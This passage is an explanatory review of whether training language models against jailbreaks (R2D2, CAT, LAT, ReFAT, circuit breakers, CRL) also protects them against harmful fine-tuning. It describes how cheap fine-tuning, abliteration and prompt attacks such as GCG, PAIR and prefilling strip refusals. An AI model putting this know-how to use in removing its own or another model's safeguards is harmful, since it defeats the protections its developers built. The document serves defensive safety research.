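# Whether training against jailbreaks protects a language model from harmful fine-tuning

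## Attacks through the prompt and attacks through the weights

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the prompt and its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. People who want the answers anyway can work on either the prompt or the weights. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the refusal training without changing the weights. People with access to the weights can instead change them until the model stops refusing, usually by fine-tuning, a short round of further training. Researchers use the term harmful fine-tuning for fine-tuning that aims to remove refusals by training the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests.

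Several research groups have given models extra training against jailbreaks, for instance by exposing them to adversarial prompts or disturbing their internal activations during training. We call these models hardened. Whether hardening also helps against someone who changes the weights is an open question. It matters to any developer that publishes its models, because a jailbreak defence is of little use if a few minutes of fine-tuning can remove it.

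### Refusal training and jailbreaks

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which includes chemistry, computer security and much else that can be used for harm. It learns to refuse harmful requests later, in far smaller rounds of training. In instruction tuning, it learns from example requests paired with suitable answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, which for a harmful request is a refusal.

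*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight jailbreaks, including translation into languages with little training data, fictional framing, persuasion, and automated search for a string of tokens that makes a refusal less likely. All eight change only the input, so the model's weights could already produce whatever the jailbroken model writes. Refusal training had suppressed that ability without removing it.

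Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Testers therefore cannot try every prompt, and the worst behaviour they find by prompting is only a lower bound on the worst the model can show.

### Changing the weights

Write θ for the weights. Fine-tuning needs a set of m examples, each a prompt uᵢ with the answer aᵢ that the trainer wants, and a loss that is large when the model gives those answers a low probability:

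L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ), summed over i = 1 … m

The gradient ∇L(θ) holds, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. In its simplest form, one gradient step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. A step normally uses a batch of examples, and one pass through the whole set is an epoch. Training on ten examples in a single batch for five epochs takes five gradient steps. The procedure is the same whether the target answers are customer-service replies or compliance with harmful requests.

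Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory in a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains only two thin matrices, whose product it adds to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 131,072, less than one per cent as many. Both belong to a wider family of attacks called tampering, which also includes direct edits to the weights and interference with a model's activations while it runs.

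An attacker can gain this kind of access through open release, a provider's fine-tuning service, or theft. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes an open-weight model as a published file that people can run and alter on their own machines and that its developer cannot recall. With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model on them. The weights never leave the provider's computers, and the provider can screen the examples and set the training procedure. Someone who steals the weights has the same freedom as someone who downloaded an open model, so *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which gives a formal account of this threat, groups theft with open release as "white box" access and treats the fine-tuning service as "black box" access.

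### The two attackers side by side

Let q be a harmful request and y(x; θ) the model's output for input x.

- The prompt attacker takes θ as given and searches for an input x such that y(x; θ) answers q.
- The weight attacker picks new weights θ′ that are reachable from θ within a budget, then types q as it stands and reads y(q; θ′).

The attack budget covers examples, gradient steps and trials of different settings. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes an attacker who has enough harmful examples but cannot afford to train a language model from scratch. An attacker who could afford that would not need the defended model, so no defence would make sense. The paper defines a model's resistance as strong if its harmfulness stays below a threshold φ however many steps the attacker takes, and as weak if crossing φ takes more steps than the budget allows. Weak resistance is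 a matter of degree, and most of the practical argument is about how many steps a defence has to survive, and at which learning rates, to count as resistant.

The two attacks also give the attacker different things. A jailbreak may work on one request and fail on the next, and a provider that learns of it can retrain the model. A model with altered weights answers later requests without a further search for prompts, and whoever holds the weights can copy and share them. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so the attacker gets a poor answer. Fine-tuning need not reduce capability in this way. It is also no more laborious once the attacker has the weights. In the experiments of Che and colleagues, tampering attacks took less computation, counted in passes through the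 network, than the leading prompt attacks.

### Measuring compliance and knowledge

Early jailbreak papers often counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. Souly and colleagues built the StrongREJECT score to correct this. A second language model reads the request and the response and gives three ratings: whether the response is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0), how specific it is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (c, from 1 to 5). After rescaling, the score is

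score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, as does an answer with the minimum ratings for specificity and convincingness. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. To check the score, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses. The automated score's ranking of jailbreak methods by effectiveness had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. A ranking based on a plain search for refusal phrases had a correlation of −0.39, so it tended to put the methods in the wrong order.

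An attack's measured success rate can depend mostly on how success is judged. For translation attacks, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a success rate of 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% by an evaluator that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. On one of their three models, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed merely translated the request back into English. Their evaluator ran on a different language model from the original StrongREJECT evaluator, so the earlier check against human raters does not validate it. They also sent one model the same 50 unaltered requests 100 times each, with ordinary random sampling. Half of the requests drew at least one response that the stricter evaluator scored as harmful, so a single refusal is weak evidence of safety.

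Careless fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it neither refuses nor says anything useful. Keyword matching would count its incoherent output as a successful attack, while StrongREJECT would score it near 0, the same as if the model had refused. A low StrongREJECT score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model resisted the attack, unless the tester has also checked that the model still works.

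StrongREJECT measures willingness and competence together. To measure knowledge alone, researchers often use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology, so guessing scores about 0.25. Che and colleagues measured 0.70 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary open-weight chat model of modest size from Meta. The questions cover topics close to dangerous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive material. According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge for misuse, but a high score does not prove it dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows. The test matters most for unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge and not only the willingness to use it.

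### The discovery of 2023

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning strips refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where customers controlled only the number of epochs. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and reported the share rated 5. Shortly afterwards, in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) similarly fine-tuned GPT-4, then the most capable model available, and judged its responses to 59 test prompts by hand.

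| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% | Qi and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, an ordinary instruction set | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
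| GPT-4 | 340 harmful examples | 6.8% | 94.9% | Zhan and colleagues |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the one on Llama 2 took five gradient steps. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the examples had changed how the models responded to harmful requests in general, rather than teaching them a few answers to memorise. The researchers estimated that the GPT-4 attack cost under $245. It barely reduced the model's general ability, with its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, falling from 0.820 to 0.813.

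In the Alpaca row, refusals weakened even though the data contain no attack. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that OpenAI's filter blocked the harmful datasets the researchers submitted for GPT-4 but accepted benign ones. Fine-tuning on the benign datasets was enough to raise the model's mean harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on a five-point scale. Screening the examples, a provider's main advantage over someone who releases weights, therefore gives incomplete protection.

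These models are long out of date, and providers have since tightened their screening. But *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the fine-tuning services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could still produce models without working safeguards, and argued that completely solving prompt jailbreaks would not solve this problem. However, the 2023 experiments concern refusals that came from ordinary instruction tuning and RLHF, so they do not settle what happens to a model trained specifically against jailbreaks.

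### Open-weight models in 2026

Removing refusals from models has become a hobby. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts over 6,000 models whose refusals users have removed through abliteration, a direct edit of the weights, up from about 600 in 2024. Financial Times reporters used a free tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times, 2026). The tool's maker says models altered with it have been downloaded 13 million times, but his word is the only source for that figure. Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, since many people want uncensored models for harmless reasons.

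Guidance for developers has changed accordingly. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called risk mitigation for open-weight models immature and noted that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse protective techniques. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers planning a release have to assess the whole range of variants others might make from the model, and current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats tampering evaluations as a separate class of safeguard, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test bed for them.

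Jailbreak resistance is valuable to a provider that keeps its weights private and sells no fine-tuning, even if it gives no protection against fine-tuning. An open-weight developer can't rely on external filters on prompts and outputs, because users who run the model on their own hardware can leave them out. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which those users can modify. If hardening against jailbreaks also gave some resistance to tampering (carryover), it would be one of the few protections that remain in a downloaded copy of the model.

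### Two expectations

Training against jailbreaks could also protect a model from harmful fine-tuning if it removes the internal features and associations that the network needs to compose harmful output. No prompt could then elicit that output, and an attacker with the weights would have to rebuild what is missing. Ten fine-tuning examples can change a model's behavior, but they are too few to teach it virology. Li and colleagues concluded that their unlearning method does more than hide knowledge. Simple classifiers applied to the treated models' activations recovered the right answers at only slightly better than chance, and an automated jailbreak search that broke an untreated model in fewer than 50 steps produced only gibberish from the treated one after 2,500. This evidence is suggestive, but the jailbreak search covered only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and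 both tests left the weights fixed, whereas a fine-tuning attacker changes them.

The opposite expectation is that training against jailbreaks only keeps prompts from eliciting harmful capabilities that remain in the model. Qi and colleagues leaned toward this view of ordinary safety training when they wrote that it makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". Training against jailbreaks searches for weights at which many inputs produce refusals, but it puts no condition on nearby weights, so it doesn't guarantee protection from fine-tuning. Weights at which every jailbreak fails can be five gradient steps away from weights at which every jailbreak succeeds.

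The two accounts differ in what an attacker would need to restore harmful output. If jailbreak training removed the underlying capability, the attacker should need data that contain the missing knowledge and roughly as much training as it took to teach it originally. If it only blocked the ways of reaching that capability, a few steps of fine-tuning should be enough, even on examples that have little to do with the attacker's request. Partial removal would fall in between. To detect it, a tester has to run the same attack, with the same amount of data and training, on both the hardened model and the model it was made from.

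## How models are trained to resist jailbreaks

Ordinary refusal training shows a model harmful requests in plain wording, with refusals as the target answers. Most hardening methods add an adversary, an optimisation routine that alters each training example so that the model is more likely to comply. The model then has to learn to refuse in spite of the alteration. This is adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the general objective as

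min over θ of E[ max over δ in T(x) of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer the trainer wants, L is the fine-tuning loss for that answer, and E is the average over the training set. T(x) is the set of alterations δ that the adversary may make. Each round of training starts with the inner part of the formula, where the adversary looks for a damaging δ while the weights θ stay fixed. The trainer then holds that δ fixed and takes a gradient step on the weights.

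The methods differ mainly in T(x), which determines where the adversary acts. A language model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total for that token, called the residual stream, and the model computes next-token probabilities from the final total. The intermediate values are called activations. An adversary can change the tokens, the embeddings or the activations. It could also change θ, as a fine-tuning attacker does.

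### Adversarial suffixes: R2D2

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) trains a model against adversarial text prompts. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built the method around greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that adds tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping them to make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. Producing a single GCG prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters took about 20 minutes, which was far too slow to use in a training loop. They therefore kept a pool of 180 half-finished attack prompts and continued improving them as the model changed.

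1. Draw 8 prompts from the pool.
2. With the weights fixed, run 5 GCG steps on each prompt.
3. With the prompts fixed, take a gradient step on the weights to reduce the loss below.

L(θ) = − log p(refusal | x; θ) − log(1 − p(harmful | x; θ)) + L_chat(θ)

The toward loss is the term that falls as a fixed refusal sentence becomes more likely, and the away loss is the term that falls as the harmful opening becomes less likely. L_chat, an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, keeps the model useful. The researchers ran 500 rounds, resetting a fifth of the pool every 50, which took 16 hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

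The away loss shrinks as the harmful opening becomes less likely. It is 2.30 when the opening has a probability of 0.9 and 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. Making the opening even rarer would barely lower the loss, so the objective is met once the model stops beginning harmful answers, even if it could still write them.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B. In their early 2024 tests, GCG succeeded against the resulting model in 5.9% of cases, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. They counted an attack as successful if the model carried out the harmful request or clearly tried to, even clumsily. StrongREJECT, by contrast, also rates the quality of the answer.

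The protection was much weaker against attacks very different from GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request over several rounds until one version works. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested the R2D2 model in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* and found that GCG succeeded in 7.8% of cases and PAIR in 59.9%. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that R2D2 often refused harmless requests. All 18 attacks in the HarmBench comparison work through the model's input, so its results provide no evidence about harmful fine-tuning.

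### Perturbed embeddings: CAT

GCG is slow because tokens are discrete. There is nothing halfway between two words, so the search has to try many substitutions one after another. Embeddings are lists of numbers that can change by any amount, so an adversary can follow the gradient directly. Xhonneux and colleagues used this in continuous adversarial training (CAT). Their adversary adds a small vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token, with the length of every δᵢ at most ε, and repeats the step

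δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(harmful | E(x) + δ; θ))

where E(x) is the prompt's sequence of embeddings, α is the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to δ. After ten such steps the trainer fixes δ and updates the model to reduce

L(θ) = − log p(refusal | E(x) + δ; θ) + log p(harmful | E(x) + δ; θ) + L_chat(θ)

The researchers set ε at 0.05 to 0.1, measured relative to the average size of the model's own embeddings, and trained only LoRA adapters.

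The away term differs from R2D2's. Because log p(harmful) has no lower limit, training could keep reducing it to the detriment of everything else, so Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs. They had tried R2D2's version first but could not find a model that was both robust and useful. They also built a variant called CAPO, whose loss compares the model being trained with the original model and so needs no separate set of harmless conversations.

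Users can't type a perturbed embedding, because it usually doesn't correspond to any word. The paper's research question was whether resistance to these artificial attacks extends to real prompts, and to a fair degree it does. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) later reported that CAT cut the success rate of GCG on Mistral-7B from 63.5% to 19.9% and that of PAIR from 69.7% to 45.7%. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that training with R2D2 took 299 times as much computation as CAT. The attacks they describe for their robustness evaluation are all prompt attacks, so CAT's success against them is no evidence about whether it resists an attacker who fine-tunes the model.

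### Perturbed activations: latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies attacks to a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. The argument for it is that the inner layers represent a prompt in a form more abstract than its wording. Thousands of differently worded jailbreaks might therefore produce much the same shift in activations, and a model that withstands that shift would withstand all of them.

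Split the model into a part f, which turns the prompt into activations at some layer, and a part g, which turns those activations into an answer. In the untargeted form, the adversary adds whatever δ makes the desired answer least likely:

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), refusal)

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) developed this form to address failures that developers have not yet found, since it needs no examples of the harmful behaviour. They used it to remove trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, and to defend against classes of attack that they had left out of training.

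Hardening a chat model is a different situation, because the developer knows quite well what the attacker wants. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore gave the adversary a target. It chooses δ to reduce

− log p(harmful | f(x) + δ; θ) − log(1 − p(refusal | f(x) + δ; θ))

With δ fixed, the trainer updates the weights on the same expression with the two answers exchanged, plus a loss on harmless prompts:

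L(θ) = − log p(refusal | f(x) + δ; θ) − log(1 − p(harmful | f(x) + δ; θ)) + L_harmless(θ)

For Llama 3, L_harmless penalised any difference between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the original model. The adversary altered activations in layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, with a separate limit on the size of δ in each. It altered them only at the prompt's positions, because if it could also alter the answer's activations, it could determine the answer directly.

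The jailbreak-resistant models in that paper combine refusal training, embedding attacks like those in CAT, and targeted LAT, so the results reflect all three. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 2024, the success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9% for GCG and from 48.8% to 6.8% for prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. Much of the drop came from refusal training with toward and away losses, which alone lowered the rates to 3.9% and 13.5%. The combined method lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 0.638 to 0.613. An untargeted version did about as well or slightly worse against most attacks and much worse against GCG and prefilling. In manual tests, the researchers found they could still draw out a harmful answer by framing a question as an interest in school history.

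Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the circuitry behind harmful behaviour, and they wrote that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this. They ran a fine-tuning attack only on models that had undergone unlearning, where LAT slowed the return of the unlearned knowledge but did not prevent it. They did not fine-tune the jailbreak-resistant models, so they did not test whether LAT had removed the harmful circuitry from those models or would protect them from harmful fine-tuning.

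### Removing the refusal direction: ReFAT

The adversaries in CAT and LAT have to search for a perturbation anew in every round. Yu and colleagues replaced the search with a calculation. At each layer they take the average activation on harmful requests and subtract the average on harmless ones:

v = mean of h(x) over harmful x − mean of h(x) over harmless x

Here h(x) is the activation at the last token of the user's message, just before the model answers. The vector v is the refusal direction. Earlier interpretability work found that removing this direction from the activations of many chat models makes them stop refusing.

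Yu and colleagues presented evidence that ordinary jailbreaks do much the same thing. They collected successful prompts from four kinds of attack and measured how each attack shifted the model's activations. On average, the shift pointed away from v far more than chance would explain. They then ran the same jailbreaks while resetting the activations' component along v to its usual value for harmful requests, and the success rates dropped sharply. The second experiment is stronger evidence because it intervenes on the supposed cause.

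They also claimed that removing v comes close to the worst possible perturbation. This is harder to accept because they compared it with 99 random directions, and a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions rarely has any particular effect. A perturbation found by gradient search, like the one in LAT, would have been a tougher comparison.

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) turns the finding into a training method. Every four steps, the trainer computes v afresh at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. During an update on a harmful request, the trainer removes these vectors from the activations with probability k and leaves the activations alone otherwise. Writing H(x) for the activations at all layers, V for the set of refusal directions and z for a harmless request, the loss is

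L(θ) = − k · E[log p(refusal | H(x) − V; θ)] − (1 − k) · E[log p(refusal | H(x); θ)] − E[log p(helpful | H(z); θ)]

The model is thus trained to refuse harmful requests without its clearest signal that they are harmful. Training updates only LoRA adapters, and the signal is no longer removed once training ends.

In 2024, Yu and colleagues tested several defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same attacks and averaged the verdicts of three automated judges. The table gives the attack success rates and the computation each defence needs.

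| Added training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | Forward / backward passes (ordinary fine-tuning = 1 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | none |
| Refusal training without an adversary | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 2566 / 6 |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

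More refusal training of the usual kind produced no gain in this comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues did get large gains from refusal training, but their version also trained the model away from harmful answers, while this one only trained it towards refusals. The ranking calls for some caution because ReFAT's inventors ran the comparison and used a LAT model that its developers had already trained.

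The column for the removed refusal direction is the most relevant to whether resistance carries over to harmful fine-tuning, because that attack is also a form of tampering that requires access to the network. Every adversarial method reduced the attack's success rate somewhat, but only ReFAT, which trains against this same intervention, brought it near 10%. LAT also trains against activation perturbations, yet the attack still succeeded in 45% of cases. Resistance evidently doesn't extend far beyond the attacks used in training, even when the new attack also acts on the activations.

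ReFAT also failed against some GCG prompts that got the model to answer in Italian or slang, which the harmless requests used to compute v had not covered. None of the five attacks in the comparison changes the weights, so the results don't show whether a model that refuses without v would keep refusing after harmful fine-tuning.

### Rerouting harmful activations: RR and CRL

Representation rerouting (RR), also called circuit breaking, trains a model without searching for attacks. Zou and colleagues argued that there will always be another attack to find, whereas harmful answers have something in common whatever prompt produced them. They took a set of harmful texts and trained the model so that its activations on those texts no longer resembled the original model's.

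Let a₀(s) be the activations of the frozen original model on a text s, and a(s) those of the model in training. For harmful texts s, the rerouting loss is

L_reroute = ReLU( cos(a₀(s), a(s)) ), where cos(u, w) = u·w / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For harmless texts b, the retain loss keeps the activations where they were:

L_retain = ‖a₀(b) − a(b)‖

The cosine measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. Suppose that the original activation is (3, 4). At the start of training the new activation is also (3, 4), so the cosine is 1 and the loss is 1. If training turns it to (4, 3), the cosine is (3·4 + 4·3) / (5·5) = 0.96, so the loss barely falls. At (4, −3) the two vectors are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the loss reaches its minimum. Turning further, to (−3, −4), gives a cosine of −1, but ReLU changes this to 0, so the loss stays the same. The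 loss also doesn't depend on the vector's length, so it is the same for (40, −30) as for (4, −3). Zou and colleagues nevertheless saw the activations grow much longer on harmful text.

At step t of T, the trainer draws a batch of each kind of text, runs it through both models and takes a gradient step on

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + (αt/2T) · L_retain

The rerouting loss has all the weight at the start of training and half of it at the end. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers applied this loss at layers 10 and 20, with α = 10, and trained for 150 steps with 16 examples per step, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. The harmful texts came from an uncensored model. For Llama 3, the researchers removed the requests from some of these texts and kept only the answers, because a request would have triggered the model's existing refusals and hidden the activations they wanted to reroute.

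The published method trains only LoRA adapters in layers 0 to 20, so the hardened model is the original network plus a low-rank correction, and the layers above 20 are unchanged. RR is adapted from the unlearning method of Li and colleagues, which pushes activations towards a single random vector. That method's loss did not converge in this setting, so Zou and colleagues used a loss based on cosine similarity instead.

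In 2024, RR protected against jailbreak prompts better than earlier defences. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it cut the success rate of GCG from 44.5% to 2.5% and that of prefilling from 84.9% to 3.3%, while scores on general benchmarks dropped by less than a point. However, the treated model refused more harmless messages, 6.2% of a sample of real conversations compared with 2.2% before. When prefilling supplied the start of a harmful answer, the model's activations began to diverge from those of the original model at layer 10, before it had generated any text itself. The model can then produce incoherent text instead of a polite refusal. The protection also depended on the training texts. Models trained on one category of harm resisted that category best, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime protected against other categories less well than training on a broad one.

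Zou and colleagues made the strongest claim for any of these methods. They wrote that RR makes models "intrinsically safer" by removing their ability to produce harmful outputs, whereas adversarial training only removes particular vulnerabilities. If so, an attacker would have to teach the model that ability again. But the loss trains activations at two layers to point in a new direction on harmful text, which a model could learn to do while keeping all the knowledge it had.

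The tests of RR covered more kinds of attack than most. Besides prompts, they included an attack on the input embeddings and one that changes activations directly. RR cut the success rates of both from above 80% to below 10%, though stronger embedding attacks later succeeded against it. The table of results includes no attack on the weights, so the claim of intrinsic safety rested on attacks that don't undo the changes training made to the network.

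*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) extends RR with a loss borrowed from contrastive learning, which trains a model to place some representations close together and others far apart. In contrastive representation learning (CRL), the loss for a harmful text is

L_harm = ReLU( d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m )

Here h′ is the new activation, h is the original one, p is a representation that h′ should move towards, d is a measure of distance and m is a margin. If h′ is at distance 2 from p and 2.5 from h, and m is 1, the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero only when h′ is closer to p than to h by at least m. A similar loss covers harmless texts, and the trainer minimises a weighted sum of the two.

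The paper presents circuit breaking as a special case of this formula. Dropping the distance to p, measuring the distance to h as 1 − cos(h′, h) and setting m to 1 reduces the formula to ReLU(cos(h′, h)), the rerouting loss. According to the paper, RR lacks any pressure to group harmful activations together or separate them from harmless ones. It moves the activations for each harmful text to a right angle with the original ones, without specifying which new direction they should take. A more specific target might make the change more consistent across prompts, but it doesn't require the change to survive further training.

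### Comparing the methods

Attack success rates from different papers are not directly comparable. For the same untreated model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues reported a 44.5% success rate for GCG, while Yu and colleagues reported 27.1%. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 19.7% with a StrongREJECT grader and 59.6% with HarmBench's. A drop within one paper is therefore informative, but a lower figure for RR than for ReFAT is very weak evidence that RR works better if the two figures come from separate papers.

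Hossain and colleagues made a similar complaint about defence papers in general. In their comparison of six common evaluations, the RR and LAT papers share none. The comparison is slightly unfair to the LAT paper because it leaves out the MMLU scores that Sheshadri and colleagues reported. It also covers only the choice of benchmarks, so it doesn't show which developers had fine-tuned their defended models.

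None of the methods above trains the model against an attacker who can fine-tune it. To do that, the inner part of the objective would have to cover altered weights θ′ as well as altered inputs or activations, and each attack tried during training would itself be a short training run.

| Method | What the adversary may change during training | Are the weights included? |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Tokens of the prompt | No |
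| CAT | Embeddings of the prompt, within a size limit | No |
| LAT, untargeted | Activations, within a size limit, to make the desired answer less likely | No |
| LAT, targeted | Activations at the prompt's positions, within a size limit, to produce a chosen harmful answer | No |
| ReFAT | Activations, by removing the refusal direction | No |
| RR | Nothing: the trainer supplies harmful texts and there is no adversary | No |
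| CRL | Nothing: as in RR, the loss acts on the activations of harmful and harmless texts | No |

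## Why a few fine-tuning steps can undo that training

Adversarial hardening uses gradient descent to search for weights θ* at which the model refuses harmful requests under every permitted change δ to its input or activations. A fine-tuning attacker instead changes the weights, starting from θ* and taking gradient steps to reduce a loss L_comply that is high when the model refuses. Hardening doesn't limit how fast L_comply falls as the weights move away from θ*, so two models can resist jailbreaks equally well but need very different numbers of fine-tuning steps to break.

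A firm refusal doesn't slow the attacker's first steps either. The attacker minimises −log p(harmful), and the slope of that loss with respect to the model's output scores is steepest when the harmful answer is improbable. R2D2's away loss, by contrast, is almost flat once the harmful opening is rare.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the combination of RR and LAT as algorithmically similar to TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated tampering. According to the paper, the key difference is that the simulated attacker changes activations in RR with LAT but weights in TAR.

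### A toy refusal score

This made-up example uses two weights in place of several billion. The activation h = (2, 1) represents a harmful request, and the weights w = (2, 0) turn it into a refusal score z = w·h. The model refuses whenever z is positive. Here z = 2·2 + 0·1 = 4, so the model refuses.

Suppose a jailbreak can shift h by any vector δ of length at most 1. The most damaging shift points opposite to w and lowers the score by the length of w, which is 2. The score stays at 2 or more, so every jailbreak of this size fails.

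The fine-tuning attacker leaves h alone and takes one gradient step of size 1 on the loss log(1 + eᶻ), which shrinks as z becomes negative. Its gradient with respect to w is σ(z)·h, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or 0.982 at z = 4. The step gives

w = (2, 0) − 0.982 · (2, 1) = (0.036, −0.982)

and z = −0.91. The model now complies with the original request, with no jailbreak.

More hardening of the same kind helps only a little against fine-tuning. Doubling w to (4, 0) raises the score to 8, and the worst jailbreak can lower it only to 4, so the margin doubles. The first fine-tuning step lowers the score from 8 to 3.00 and the second lowers it to −1.76, so the attacker needs two steps instead of one.

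The reason is that the score z = w·h has slope w with respect to h but slope h with respect to w. A gradient step of size η on w lowers the score by η·σ(z)·‖h‖², which is about 5 for a step of size 1 while the score is high. The number of steps needed to undo the training therefore grows roughly in proportion to the starting score, and withstanding 1,000 such steps would take a starting score near 5,000. These step counts don't carry over to a real network, where learning rates are far smaller and many layers interact. Hardening a real network can also change h, because earlier layers compute it.

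### The direction of the change

The toy attacker succeeds because it moves along the gradient, and most other movements would have much less effect. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes earlier work that mapped a "safety basin" around the weights of aligned models. Random changes within the basin left the models safe, but fine-tuning moved the weights out of it. The paper also cites attempts to freeze the small regions of weights that alignment seems to depend on. This did not preserve alignment during fine-tuning, so changing other weights must also be able to move a model out of the basin.

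*Booster* (2024) compared fine-tuning on harmful data with fine-tuning on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. Training on SST2 barely affected the model's harmfulness and did not lower its loss on harmful answers, while training on harmful data lowered that loss sharply. The paper attributes broken alignment to the gradient step on harmful data, and the comparison supports this for these two datasets. Other harmless data can still weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues found in 2023 when they fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data. A plausible reason is that instruction data, unlike sentiment labels, reward doing whatever the user asks.

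### When resistance should carry over

There is one situation in which activation-level hardening ought to help against fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes a layer's weight matrix from W to W + ΔW. For an activation h that enters the layer, the output becomes

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔW·h

Changing a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW gives the later layers the same input as if the weights had stayed at W and an adversary had added δ = ΔW·h to the layer's output, where h is the layer's input. LAT trains the model against such shifts. If the model refuses certain harmful requests under every shift of length up to ε at that layer, it must also refuse them after any change to that layer's weights that keeps ‖ΔW·h‖ ≤ ε on those requests.

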